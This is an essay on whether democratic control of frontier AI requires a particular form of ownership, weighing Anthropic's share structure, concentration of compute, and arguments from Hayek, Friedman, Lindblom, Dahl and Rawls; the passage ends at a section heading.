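# Does democratic control of AI require a particular form of ownership?

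## Ownership, control and what the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Private firms own most of these models and most of the computing power behind them. Political theorists, economists and legislators disagree about whether a democratic public can govern the technology while private firms own it. Some think the state must own all or part of it. Others think state ownership would endanger democracy. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "own" and "control" mean. Their disagreement continues a much older one over whether political freedom depends on how a society organises its economy.

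Owning something does not always mean controlling it. Safety law can stop a factory owner from putting workers on a dangerous machine, even though he owns the machine. A government can stop an arms maker from exporting without owning any shares in it. So knowing who owns an AI company is not enough to know who decides what the company does.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers and philosophers commonly treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, take the income from it, and sell it or give it away. Different people can hold different rights. A landlord keeps the rent and the right to sell, while the tenant can use the house and keep others out. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, applies the idea to productive assets and finds it hard to call any of them fully private or fully collective, because tax law gives the state a claim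 on part of the profits and health and safety rules forbid some uses. An asset is then "privately owned" if private parties hold most of the rights to it.

For a company, two parts of the bundle matter most. Control rights let a holder decide what is done with an asset, for instance by voting shares, and income rights entitle a holder to its profits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and separated the two sharply. Each ordinary (Class A) share carries one vote, but Class A shares together have only 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of seven co-founders, has the other 50.1 per cent. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The co-founders also hold about 1.7 billion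 Class A shares, including options, out of roughly 13 billion outstanding, a total estimated from the company's valuation at the offer price. They therefore have about an eighth of the income rights but a majority of the votes. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and cannot outvote them. A separate trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, which divides the control rights further.

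By this arithmetic, a government that bought every Class A share on the market would collect most of Anthropic's profits and could still lose a contested vote. A government can also gain a good deal of control while taking almost none of the income if it has a golden share, a small state holding that carries a veto over named decisions.

Furendal adds that nominal owners, whether private or public, may not control what they own. A large listed company has many scattered shareholders, and the managers who formally work for them arguably hold the real control. Where the state is the owner but citizens do not control the state, a small political elite can use the assets as it likes.

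### What there is to own: compute, models, deployment

AI in the broadest sense is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, which nobody can own. Ownership applies to the things people build with those methods and to the equipment for building them. These fall into three layers that should be considered separately.

Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. The five firms have kept buying, and their capital spending was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain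 the state of AI* (2026).

Epoch AI's ownership figures need some care because it assigns ownership informally. Outside investors or a data-centre developer may own part of what the dataset credits to a technology company, and the chips may be collateral for a loan. Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) describes how the power supply, building, chips and computing service at a single data centre can each have a different owner. The dataset's "China" category covers sales to companies based there and does not mean ownership by the Chinese government.

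Models are the trained systems themselves. A handful of private companies own those at the frontier, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Universities led the field until the mid-2010s, then fell behind as training costs rose. Furendal cites estimates of about $900 to train Google's original Transformer model in 2017 and about $190 million for its Gemini Ultra in 2023. The capital involved has grown much larger since. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion at a price that valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some developers publish a model for anyone to download, and so give up most of their power to exclude others from it. The owners of the most prominent models generally license access instead.

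Deployment means putting a model in front of users, through a chatbot or a paid connection for other firms' software, and setting the terms of service. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The seller is often not the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud accounts, and these sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The same three companies have 61 per cent of the world cloud market, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026).

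The layers have different owners, but those owners have close commercial ties. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon rents capacity to Anthropic, owns shares in it, distributes its models and competes with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models. Contracts of this size give a supplier influence that its voting rights don't reflect.

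A government need not act on every layer at once, because a rule that binds the owners of data centres also reaches the developers who rent from them. But if the state took over a model developer without its compute, it would still have to rent from the same owners. Most of the world's publics have neither the developers nor the data centres within their jurisdiction. More than 70 per cent of AI compute is in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Understanding AI. Emerging economies have only 17 per cent of the cloud zones equipped for AI, according to OECD figures cited by ABC Color. A form of ownership that gave American voters control over AI would not, by itself, give Brazilian voters any.

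### Control, oversight and access

Democratic control means the power of citizens, through accountable institutions, to set the goals and limits of AI development and to change them later. Democratic oversight is the weaker power to obtain information, investigate and impose sanctions, without directing development. A legislature that can summon a company's executives, inspect its safety tests and fine it for lying has oversight. It has control if it can also ban the training of a certain kind of system or set research priorities, and can reverse those decisions after the next election.

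The words "change them later" exclude some arrangements that may look democratic at first. If voters approved a permanent charter for a private developer and could never amend it, they would have exercised control once and then lost it. They would also lose control of a nationalised laboratory if no later government could remove its managers.

Much of the dispute over private ownership concerns how far oversight falls short of control. Furendal writes that while AI remains in private hands, citizens can "only react to or try to circumscribe" the important decisions of AI companies. This seems more persuasive about setting companies' goals than about limiting what they do. A statute can forbid something before any company has chosen to do it, which is more than reacting. Directing a private company towards a goal it does not share is harder, although Furendal describes one way to attempt it,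 in which public prizes reward particular innovations, collective decisions set the direction and private firms do the work. Evidence is needed to determine whether such instruments provide control or only better-informed oversight.

Control also differs from access, though people use the word "democratisation" for both. *Democratising AI*, a paper by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and partner institutions, separates four senses of the word. Democratising use makes AI tools easier for many people to get and use. Democratising development helps more people design and build AI, for example by publishing models or granting computing time. Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns, through taxes, philanthropy or company promises to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions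 about how people use, develop and share AI, and about who may do so.

In terms of the bundle of rights, wider use and development concern access to the asset, shared profits concern income rights, and only governance concerns control rights. A sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund, could hold non-voting shares in every AI company and pay each citizen a dividend, which would democratise profits without changing governance. Likewise, using ChatGPT every week does not give people a vote on what OpenAI trains next.

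The senses can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers. Others could easily use the same tools to find new toxins, so a public that deliberated on the matter might well choose to restrict them. Governance would then become more democratic while use became less so. Access can also widen without a public decision. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week, and anyone could download it. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access has no inherent value and that democratic governance arguably comes before the other three senses. That is perhaps too strong, since cheap medical advice does people good whether or not anyone voted for it, but wider access is still distinct from democratic governance.

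### Four rival claims

Four claims about ownership compete.

- Democratic control needs private ownership, because a state that owned the main productive assets would also own the means of silencing its critics.
- Democratic control needs public ownership, because private owners of so important a technology will decide the things that matter and will have the money to keep it that way.
- Democratic control needs dispersed ownership of either kind, so that no single holder, company or ministry, can dictate to everyone else. John Rawls's property-owning democracy, a market society in which productive property is held widely, is a relative of this view.
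- Democratic control depends on other institutions, such as elections, courts, competent regulators and a free press, and the form of ownership matters little once they work.

Each of these can mean several things. "Public ownership" might mean owning all of the compute, a controlling share in one developer, or a public laboratory alongside private ones. If defenders of private ownership ask only that some AI companies stay private, and defenders of public ownership ask only that some compute be public, a mixed system satisfies both. They disagree when either side insists that a whole layer, such as compute, be public or private. Dispersed ownership is also ambiguous, because income rights can be dispersed without dispersing control rights. *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell up to 20 per cent of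 the shares in its offering to ordinary investors. This would spread the profits but leave seven people with the majority of the votes.

The claim about other institutions can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that ownership is not enough without courts and elections, which any of the other three camps could accept. The stronger reading is that, given good courts and elections, changing the owner would change nothing, and only this reading conflicts with the other camps.

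### What would refute them

If a form of ownership is necessary for democratic control of AI, democratic control never occurs without it, and one clear counterexample refutes the claim. If it is sufficient, democratic control occurs wherever that form of ownership does, and one clear counterexample is again enough. A weaker claim is that the form of ownership is favourable, meaning that democratic control is more likely with it than without it when other conditions, such as national wealth or the independence of the courts, are equal. No single case can refute this claim. Testing it requires comparing many cases in which those other conditions are alike, and even then the causation may run backwards, since democracies may prefer some forms of ownership to others.

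Neither state nor private ownership is enough by itself to give citizens democratic control of AI. State ownership gives them no control under unelected rulers, nor does private ownership under a one-party government. The more useful question is whether public ownership of AI would be enough in a country that already has free elections and independent courts.

The claim that democratic control of AI requires a particular form of ownership is harder to test than its logic suggests. Perhaps no public yet controls frontier AI in the full sense. If so, AI offers no counterexample to any version of the claim, and every version survives only because there are no cases to test it against. Evidence then has to come from partial control, or from other powerful technologies that societies have governed for longer. Someone whose claim fails for electricity or nuclear power can always reply that AI is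 different, but that reply is worth considering only if they explain why the difference matters to control.

The claim that democratic control requires public ownership also becomes impossible to disprove if its defenders define ownership as control. Suppose a legislature directs a privately held AI company effectively for years. A defender of public ownership could say that the public owns the company in the sense that counts, since it holds the control rights. Every counterexample could be reclassified this way, so the claim could no longer help a government decide whether to buy shares or pass a law. To keep the question open, an analysis must first establish who holds the shares and the legal title, and then find out separately who makes the decisions.

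## The argument that political freedom needs private ownership

The claim that democracy needs private ownership owes most to two economists, who were writing about whole economies rather than any one technology. Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, argued that a democracy that tries to plan its entire economy will end up handing power to officials it cannot control. Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argued that competitive capitalism is necessary for political freedom, mainly because a government's opponents need jobs and money that the government does not control. Because the two arguments have different premises, an objection to one may not apply to the other.

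### Hayek on planning and parliament

Hayek argued against planning in a narrow sense, in which the state directs all of people's activities by one central blueprint. In Reason's *"Planning" Our Way to Serfdom*, he repeats a passage from the book which grants that everyone wants foresight in public affairs. The dispute is over whether the state should direct people in this way or create general conditions in which they can make their own plans.

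A central economic plan has to rank everything that people want. *The Road to Serfdom* gives the example of choosing between more milk for children and better wages for farm workers. Hayek argues that to settle every choice of this kind, a planner would need a complete moral code that ranks every need of every person. No society has such a code. People agree about some purposes, but they agree less as the state takes on more of them.

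Voting does not supply the missing agreement. Suppose three parties of equal size each have an economic plan, and each would rather have no plan than a rival's. All three want planning, yet every plan loses by two votes to one. Parliament can't solve this by voting clause by clause, because the parts of a plan have to fit together. So it delegates the planning to experts. Hayek accepts delegation when parliament has agreed on an aim and leaves only the details to others, but here parliament has not agreed on an aim, so the experts end up choosing that too. Parliament can complain, and can accept or reject the plan as a whole, but it can no longer direct the planning.

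The final step is that the experts' power extends beyond the economy, because economic means serve almost every human purpose, including political ones. Hayek's example is state control of foreign exchange, which lets officials decide who may travel and who may buy foreign books, although most people would expect it to leave their private lives alone. Whoever has sole control of the means decides which ends people can pursue. Divided ownership prevents this, and *The Road to Serfdom* argues that it benefits even people who own nothing. A man from a small minority who has no property is freer when other members of the minority have businesses that can employ him than he would be with a nominal share in common property.

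Hayek concludes that democracy is possible only within a competitive system of private property. He is less clear about how much state ownership is compatible with such a system. He writes that the danger begins when the state's sector passes "a certain proportion of the whole", and points to Germany in 1928, where public authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income. Bruce Caldwell, who edited the 2007 edition, reads the claim as conditional, meaning that planning would not work unless the western democracies accepted severe limits on personal liberty (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2021). That is much weaker than predicting that each nationalised industry brings dictatorship closer. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways and electricity after 1945, then lost the 1951 election and left office.

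### Friedman on who pays for dissent

Friedman accepted that capitalism does not guarantee political freedom. His first chapter lists fascist Italy, fascist Spain and Japan before the world wars as countries with mostly private enterprise and no political freedom. But he knew of no society with a large measure of political freedom that did not also use something like a free market for most of its economic activity. Economists have since tested that generalisation with statistics from many countries. Even a historical record with no exceptions could not show that an exception is impossible, so Friedman also needs to explain why political freedom would require a free market.

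Friedman's argument starts from the premise that people in a free society can campaign openly for radical change, including a change of economic system. Campaigners have to earn a living and pay for halls, paper and airtime. If the state is the only employer and owns the presses, they can campaign only if the state employs them and prints their pamphlets, and Friedman doubts that many governments could bring themselves to do this for their opponents. In a capitalist society, he argues, campaigners need only persuade a few rich people to fund them, as Engels funded Marx, or find a publisher who thinks the book will sell.

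Essential Scholars (2022), an educational project of the free-market Fraser Institute in Canada, restates the argument with numbers. If 30 groups want to hold a rally and there are 20 meeting halls, 10 groups go without under capitalism or socialism. But under socialism the 20 successful groups have all pleased the same officials, whereas private donors and entrepreneurs have varied tastes, so the public hears a wider range of opinion. Private ownership also gives someone a reason to build another hall. This version of the argument requires that owners differ from one another and that newcomers can enter, in addition to private title.

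One of Friedman's own examples supports this. In 1947, after a congressional committee had investigated communism in the film industry, the heads of the main Hollywood studios agreed not to employ suspected communists. Their blacklist came to cover about 150 writers. Friedman condemns it as collusion to stop voluntary exchange, and credits the profit motive with breaking it. Independent producers bought scripts that blacklisted writers sold under false names, and one script, by Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award under the name "Robert Rich". Friedman's account is accurate, but the blacklist lasted over a decade in a privately owned industry, and the writers who found work had to do it in secret. Smaller producers let them back in after a few large owners, under political pressure, had shut them out.

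Friedman's other example is that the BBC, then a state monopoly, kept Winston Churchill off the radio from 1933 until the war because his warnings about Hitler were too controversial. He overstates this, since Churchill gave a BBC talk on the causes of war in November 1934. Newspapers illustrate his argument better. When the *Evening Standard* dropped Churchill's column in 1938 over his views on foreign policy, the *Daily Telegraph* took him on. Still, although the state monopoly of broadcasting narrowed debate, Britain also had a private press and remained a democracy throughout.

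In a 2002 preface, Friedman revised his view of what capitalism protects. He separated civil freedom, such as freedom of speech and assembly, from political freedom, the power to choose a government. He had concluded from Hong Kong under British rule, where voters decided little, that a society could have economic and civil freedom without political freedom, though he still thought economic freedom was necessary for both. The distinction matters for democratic control because the argument about patrons explains how critics of a government can make a living and be heard, but not how voters come to decide anything.

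### Macpherson and Schumpeter

The best-known reply to Friedman came from C. B. Macpherson, a Canadian political theorist, in "Elegant Tombstones" (1968). Friedman began with an imaginary economy of independent households that can each feed themselves, so nobody can force them to trade. He then claimed that a modern economy is equally free of coercion, provided that people can refuse any particular exchange. Macpherson pointed out that this is a weaker condition than being able to refuse to trade at all. A worker without capital can turn down any particular employer but still has to work for someone, so by Friedman's own test he is coerced.

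I think Macpherson is right about this, and his objection refutes the claim that capitalism coordinates people without coercing them. It is less effective against the argument about dissent.

 

A dissenter who must work for somebody is still safer with many possible employers than with one. Hayek had already conceded that few people ever have much choice of occupation, but he insisted that having some choice matters.

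Macpherson also replied to the argument about dissent that Friedman had shown only that a socialist government could starve its critics, not that it would. Friedman's defenders can reply that nobody should have to rely on a government's restraint. But a state employer can be constrained, as when tenure and the courts protect judges and public university professors who criticise the state that pays them. *Capitalism and Freedom* does not show that such protections must fail when the state owns more. *Friedman, Liberalism and the Meaning of Negative Freedom* (2009) likewise concludes that Friedman did not show that capitalism is necessary for political freedom.

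Joseph Schumpeter, another Austrian economist, had argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that socialism and democracy were compatible. He defined democracy as a method of choosing governments, in which politicians compete for votes to win the power to decide. He defined socialism as control of production by a central authority, which doesn't rule out such competition. Schumpeter attached conditions, including a capable civil service and a limit on the range of questions that politicians settle. An agency outside daily politics could run the factories instead of elected politicians. He also warned that socialist democracy might be more of a sham than capitalist democracy.

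This comes close to accepting Hayek's account of delegation but denies that delegation destroys democracy, since voters can still dismiss the government. Elections may well survive state ownership on these terms. But citizens might still not control what the state owned, because the agency that prevents politicians from interfering in the factories also prevents voters from influencing the factories through those politicians.

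Hayek's premises that an assembly cannot agree on a plan for everything and that a sole controller of the means can dictate ends are both plausible. Friedman's claim that dissenters need several independent sources of income is also plausible. Together, these claims make a strong case against a state that owns nearly everything, but they do not show that democracy requires any particular industry to be private.

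### The case against nationalising AI

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies Hayek's warning to AI. It rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (government shareholdings or profit-sharing partnerships). It opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company, and the share purchases that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

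The institute argues that once the government co-owns AI companies, officials must decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to accept. Companies would then do better by pleasing officials than by outdoing competitors, and officials would protect the companies they had chosen. The institute cites OECD reports that found politically motivated interference in state-owned enterprises and a risk that they become channels for patronage and political finance. It also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and prices, and decided that the only remedy was to abolish the board. In AI, officials could also favour or penalise companies for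 what their models tell users.

One example that R Street gives as a warning involves ownership directly. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Many voters, though, would expect public control of a steel company to do that. Democratic control of AI is also meant to take some decisions away from managers, which is politicisation in a broad sense. The real danger is that officials may use their discretion to reward friends and punish critics.

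Officials can do that without owning anything. Kahn's airlines were private companies. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, and those broadcasters are also private, although they depend on the state for access to the airwaves. These cases are evidence against giving officials discretion over particular firms, whoever owns the shares. R Street's preferred alternatives, broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, are consistent with that reading and with Hayek's distinction between rules that the state announces in advance for everyone and orders that it issues case by case. By the same standard, a public fund with non-voting shares might be less dangerous than a licensing board with wide discretion. R Street would disagree, because it expects any government stake to give officials more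 ways to apply pressure.

### How many owners are enough

R Street argues that a decentralised industry, with multiple models and competing perspectives, protects people against concentrated power. This argument also relies on Friedman's premise that there are many independent owners. Frontier AI only partly fits that premise, because it has about five main developers and five companies own most of the compute.

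Political freedom is much safer with five owners of AI than with one, because a campaign group that OpenAI refuses to serve can try Google. But the companies share suppliers and investors, and a government that wanted a group cut off would have few executives to persuade. The main Hollywood studios were also rivals in 1947, when they agreed not to employ ten film-makers who had refused to tell Congress whether they were communists.

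R Street notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. Anthropic is a fair example, though few sources could supply the capital that another such entrant would now need. The nearest equivalent of Hollywood's independent producers may be developers who publish their models for anyone to download. A campaign can probably draft leaflets or translate speeches with a model some way behind the frontier, but that model won't be enough if the campaign's opponents have the best systems and those systems are much more persuasive.

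Friedman's argument therefore counts against a monopoly of any layer of AI, public or private. If the state bought one of five developers, a dissenter could still turn to the other four. If the state took over all the compute, every developer would need its permission to operate. A merger that left one private owner of the compute would create much the same dependence. In either case, dissenters could still seek support from newspapers, unions and rich donors outside the AI industry. But the more the rest of the economy relies on AI, the less this protects them, because control of AI comes closer to what Hayek described as control of the means for all ends.

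Hayek and Friedman gave different advice about industries with few owners. *The Road to Serfdom* warns that a state which lets enormous concentrations of private power grow cannot leave them entirely in private control. Where monopoly is unavoidable, Hayek preferred strict state control of private monopolies, including price controls, to state management, because a government that runs a monopoly must admit its own fault before it can correct an abuse. He allowed that state ownership might well be best if only a single industry were in question, but he worried about combining many monopolies under one owner. Friedman, in his second chapter, thought an unregulated private monopoly was the least of the evils so long as it was tolerable. A government following Hayek's advice could regulate frontier AI tightly without abandoning the case for private property.

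### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek's other argument against planning was that no central authority can collect and process the scattered information about needs and costs that people use when they trade. Some writers think AI changes this. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who believes that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, an economics paper, says that powerful AI could favour central control by making explicit the know-how that only people on the spot used to have, and by processing far more data than a head office could before. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* objects that such arguments blur the differences between kinds of knowledge.

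A planner with perfect information would still have to choose between more milk for children and higher wages for farm workers. Better computation does not make people agree on that choice. It would also make the planner more effective, so if AI weakens Hayek's argument about knowledge, it makes his argument about power more urgent.

Daron Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, also thinks decentralisation is desirable, but does not expect an unregulated AI industry to provide it. He argues that control of data keeps new competitors out, and that businesses that depend on constant online engagement and targeted advertising spread outrage and extremism, which harms democratic participation. Governments that want to keep power dispersed may therefore have to regulate the companies that are gathering it.

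## The argument that private ownership of AI defeats democratic control

Acemoglu assumes that a government can regulate the companies that are gathering power. Several political theorists have doubted this, or have thought regulation would not be enough even if it worked. Their four main arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. The arguments also lead to different remedies, only some of which involve state ownership.

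### Lindblom on the privileged position of business

The Yale political scientists Charles Lindblom and Robert Dahl helped found pluralism, the theory that public policy results from bargaining among many competing interest groups. Lindblom later argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business was not just another such group. Menninger's *Political Science and the Corporation* (2022) quotes him as saying that the big company "does not fit" into democratic theory.

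In a market society, officials make the laws and run the courts, while business people decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. The public depends on both groups, but a government can command only the officials. It can forbid a company to pollute a river, but to get the company to expand, it has to make expansion profitable. When investment falls, people lose their jobs and blame the government at the next election. Politicians who want to stay in office therefore have to keep business fairly content, even if no one lobbies them.

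"The Market as Prison" (1982) argues that the threat of lost investment deters reform. If a proposed law lowers expected profits, companies invest less, and the public suffers. This happens without anyone planning to punish the public, because a manager who cancels an expansion when new rules are coming is only doing his job. Lindblom's example was a chemical plant in his town whose fumes irritated people's eyes. The town and state governments both hesitated to act because the plant might move to another state.

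In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland illustrates the argument with the factory that Tesla built in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people. Tesla promised 12,000 jobs to begin with. The state's leaders met Elon Musk in person, and the German government offered 1.14 billion euros for a battery plant beside the factory, though Tesla later turned down the subsidy. Yet Tesla still had to follow environmental law and its procedures. Residents brought legal challenges, and at the start of 2022 the company still had only provisional permits. The factory opened in March 2022, about eight months late.

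Furendal thinks AI could give its owners the same kind of power over decisions that legislatures formally make. Supporting his view, the five largest owners of compute invest so much that if a government frightened them into cutting back, the effect would soon show in the growth figures. But data centres employ few people once built, so a town that loses one loses fewer jobs than it would if it lost a car plant. Companies also cannot move a data centre they have already built, although they can put the next one elsewhere. Their leverage is therefore greatest over new investment, and it depends on how cheaply they can go to another country, which economists have tried to model formally.

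Business people also make many decisions that customers do not control. Lindblom pointed out that consumers can refuse a product but cannot decide which products a company develops. *Take Back the Future* (2024), from the British think tank Common Wealth, borrows an example from Nik Marda of Mozilla: the market is more likely to produce AI that helps landlords screen tenants than AI that helps tenants screen landlords, even if the second would do more good. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy makes a related argument in *The Means of Prediction*. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, Kasy traces power over AI to control of data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy. Whoever controls these chooses what an algorithm is designed to maximise, which on social media has meant clicks on advertisements.

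Owning the company is only one way to change what an algorithm maximises. A government could pay for the tenants' tool without buying the landlords' tool, and a law could forbid platforms from optimising children's feeds for time spent. The state also could not buy everything on Kasy's list, because expertise belongs to engineers, who can resign.

Lindblom's third worry was that business money shapes the opinions of voters, who then elect governments that suit business. A 1978 review of the book in *The New York Review of Books* noted that Mobil Oil had bought an advertisement in *The New York Times* to attack it. AI companies lobby and advertise too, but their chatbots also answer political questions from hundreds of millions of people. If an owner slanted those answers, it would cost less than Mobil's advertisement and be much harder to notice.

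### Markets or private owners?

An article in *The Public Interest* sets out the pluralist reply that the power of business rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy, the skill of particular companies and the strength of their opponents. Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* starts from Lindblom's analysis and concludes that business often loses policy fights despite its advantages. Lindblom, however, thought that the reforms most threatening to business never reach the agenda. His claim is hard to test because a reform that is never proposed leaves no record of a business victory.

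Lindblom conceded that markets repress change without stopping it. Companies exaggerate the harm that rules will do them, as Chrysler did when it blamed environmental regulation for financial troubles that almost certainly had other causes. Governments also soften new controls with tax benefits or loan guarantees so that companies keep investing. On Lindblom's account, a public can therefore regulate private owners, but it may have to pay them to accept the rules.

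It is also doubtful that private ownership is the source of the problem Lindblom described. According to a note in Ferguson and Rogers's reprint of "The Market as Prison" in *The Political Economy*, he expected the automatic punishment to persist under public ownership, though perhaps in a milder form. The managers of a state-owned company that sells in a market also need a reason to expand, and they too may cut back when costs rise. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, similarly trace many of the dangers of AI to an economy organised around growth. A state laboratory racing a foreign competitor would face much the same pressure.

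Lindblom did not think abolishing markets was the answer either. According to *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007), he held that no democratic nation state has ever arisen without a market system, but that no market society can become fully democratic. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books found in *Politics and Markets* a hint of a programme that would keep the market but replace private enterprise with worker control, partly on the model of Yugoslavia. The reviewer added that anyone who advocated liberal democracy there was likely to be jailed.

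The historian Robert Hessen made a cruder objection, which Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4161* (2023) repeats. He argued that if politics decides everything, it hardly matters whether the dictator is Mao Tse-tung or a majority of voters. That is a reason not to put every decision to a vote, but Lindblom complained that voters could not decide some ordinary things, such as how much a chemical plant may pollute.

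Furendal draws a stronger conclusion for AI than Lindblom's text alone supports. He considers structural power the best reason for some collective ownership. Taxing and redistributing AI profits would leave that power in place, he argues, and the companies might grow strong enough to undermine regulation. But a company that can defeat a safety bill can presumably also defeat a nationalisation bill, which threatens it far more. Furendal's defenders could reply that a government has to win only once to buy shares but must defend a regulation every year. This reply has some force, but later governments can sell the shares, as Britain's did with most of its nationalised industries in the 1980s and 1990s.

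### Dahl on governing the firm

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in the state, it is also justified in companies, whether or not they influence the government. He reasoned that people who have to obey an association's decisions are entitled to an equal vote on them, provided they are about equally able to judge their own interests. Employees have to obey decisions made by their company's managers. Dahl concluded that anyone who rejects this reasoning for companies has to explain why it holds for states.

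One possible argument against democracy within firms is that employees can resign. Dahl replied that citizens can also move to another town, and that this is not a reason to abolish town elections. Another argument is that shareholders own the company. Dahl replied that people's right to govern themselves outranks a right to corporate property. He preferred firms that their workers own collectively and govern with one vote each.

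Critics have pointed out that hardly any institution works like this, including democratic government. Voters, rather than ministry staff, elect the minister, because the ministry exists to serve voters. This objection is especially strong for AI. If Anthropic's employees took over the votes that seven co-founders now hold, thousands of people would decide instead of seven, but nearly everyone who uses the models or loses work to them would still have no vote. Furendal notes that worker cooperatives would do nothing for people displaced by automation.

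He therefore starts from a broader premise, that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. He adds that AI executives need the public's authorisation to decide, even if they want what the public wants. This premise suits AI better than Dahl's, but it makes the electorate much harder to define. Dahl's electorate was a firm's employees, whereas a frontier model also affects users in Brazil, illustrators who have lost commissions and families who live beside a data centre. Common Wealth would add the badly paid workers who label data and moderate content, often for contractors. It accepts that making individual firms more democratic is only part of the answer, because the supply chain is complicated.

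A less drastic reply is that a legislature authorises private companies to act within limits that it sets and can change. Nobody elects the directors of a drug company, but regulators appointed by elected politicians decide which drugs it may sell. The real disagreement between Furendal and defenders of regulation is whether this is enough authorisation. Even putting elected or representative people on the board doesn't require changing who owns the shares. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of most companies with more than 2,000 staff, although the chairman, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a casting vote. Furendal himself suggests board seats for civil society groups.

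### Rawls's five regimes

John Rawls compared whole economic systems in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). One of his tests was whether a system secures what he called the fair value of the political liberties. This standard requires equal rights to vote and stand for office, and it also requires that people with similar abilities and motivation have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their wealth or class.

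| Regime | Who owns productive property | How the political liberties fare |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Private owners, however few | Citizens have equal rights in law only |
| Welfare-state capitalism | A small class of private owners, whom the state taxes to pay for benefits | Large owners keep control of the economy and much of politics |
| State socialism | The state, under one party and a central plan | The party denies citizens the basic liberties themselves |
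| Property-owning democracy | Private owners, spread across the population | Citizens have fair value |
| Liberal socialism | Society, with competing firms that their workers may manage | Citizens have fair value |

Rawls's argument does not favor either private or collective ownership, because both are found among the regimes that he thought could satisfy his principles of justice and among those he rejected. He thought a country should choose between the two acceptable regimes, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism, according to its history and traditions.

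Rawls's rejection of the welfare state is the part of his argument that matters most for AI. Several technology executives have supported a universal basic income to share the gains from AI. Even a generous one would leave a few people owning the companies, and Rawls thought that people who own so much will also dominate politics. He wanted to spread property and skills before people enter the market, instead of compensating the losers afterwards. On this view, income rights matter to political control even when they carry no votes. The seven co-founders of Anthropic hold shares and options worth well over $100 billion at the offer price, and they can spend the proceeds on politics. Even a sovereign wealth fund with non-voting shares could therefore affect politics, by narrowing the gap between what the companies' owners and other citizens can spend on elections.

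Another argument for sharing the income is that the public helped create the models, which learned from everyone's writing and images. Common Wealth concludes from this that everyone should share in governing AI as well as in its benefits. Furendal treats the data as a commons that companies have enclosed, but he concludes that this justifies compensation and that taxes could provide it. He seems right, since a builder who uses your bricks without asking owes you for them, but you don't gain the right to design the house.

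One reply to Rawls is that a country could keep money out of politics without changing who owns property. Rawls favoured public funding of elections, and he criticised *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending. If such limits worked, welfare-state capitalism might pass his test. Rawls doubted that they would be enough where ownership was very unequal, but he offered little evidence. Campaign limits would also not stop businesses from threatening to withhold investment, which was Lindblom's concern. And because Rawls was describing whole economies, his argument does not rule out concentrated ownership in one industry. It would apply much more strongly if AI companies came to own a large part of a country's capital.

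### Owners who behave well

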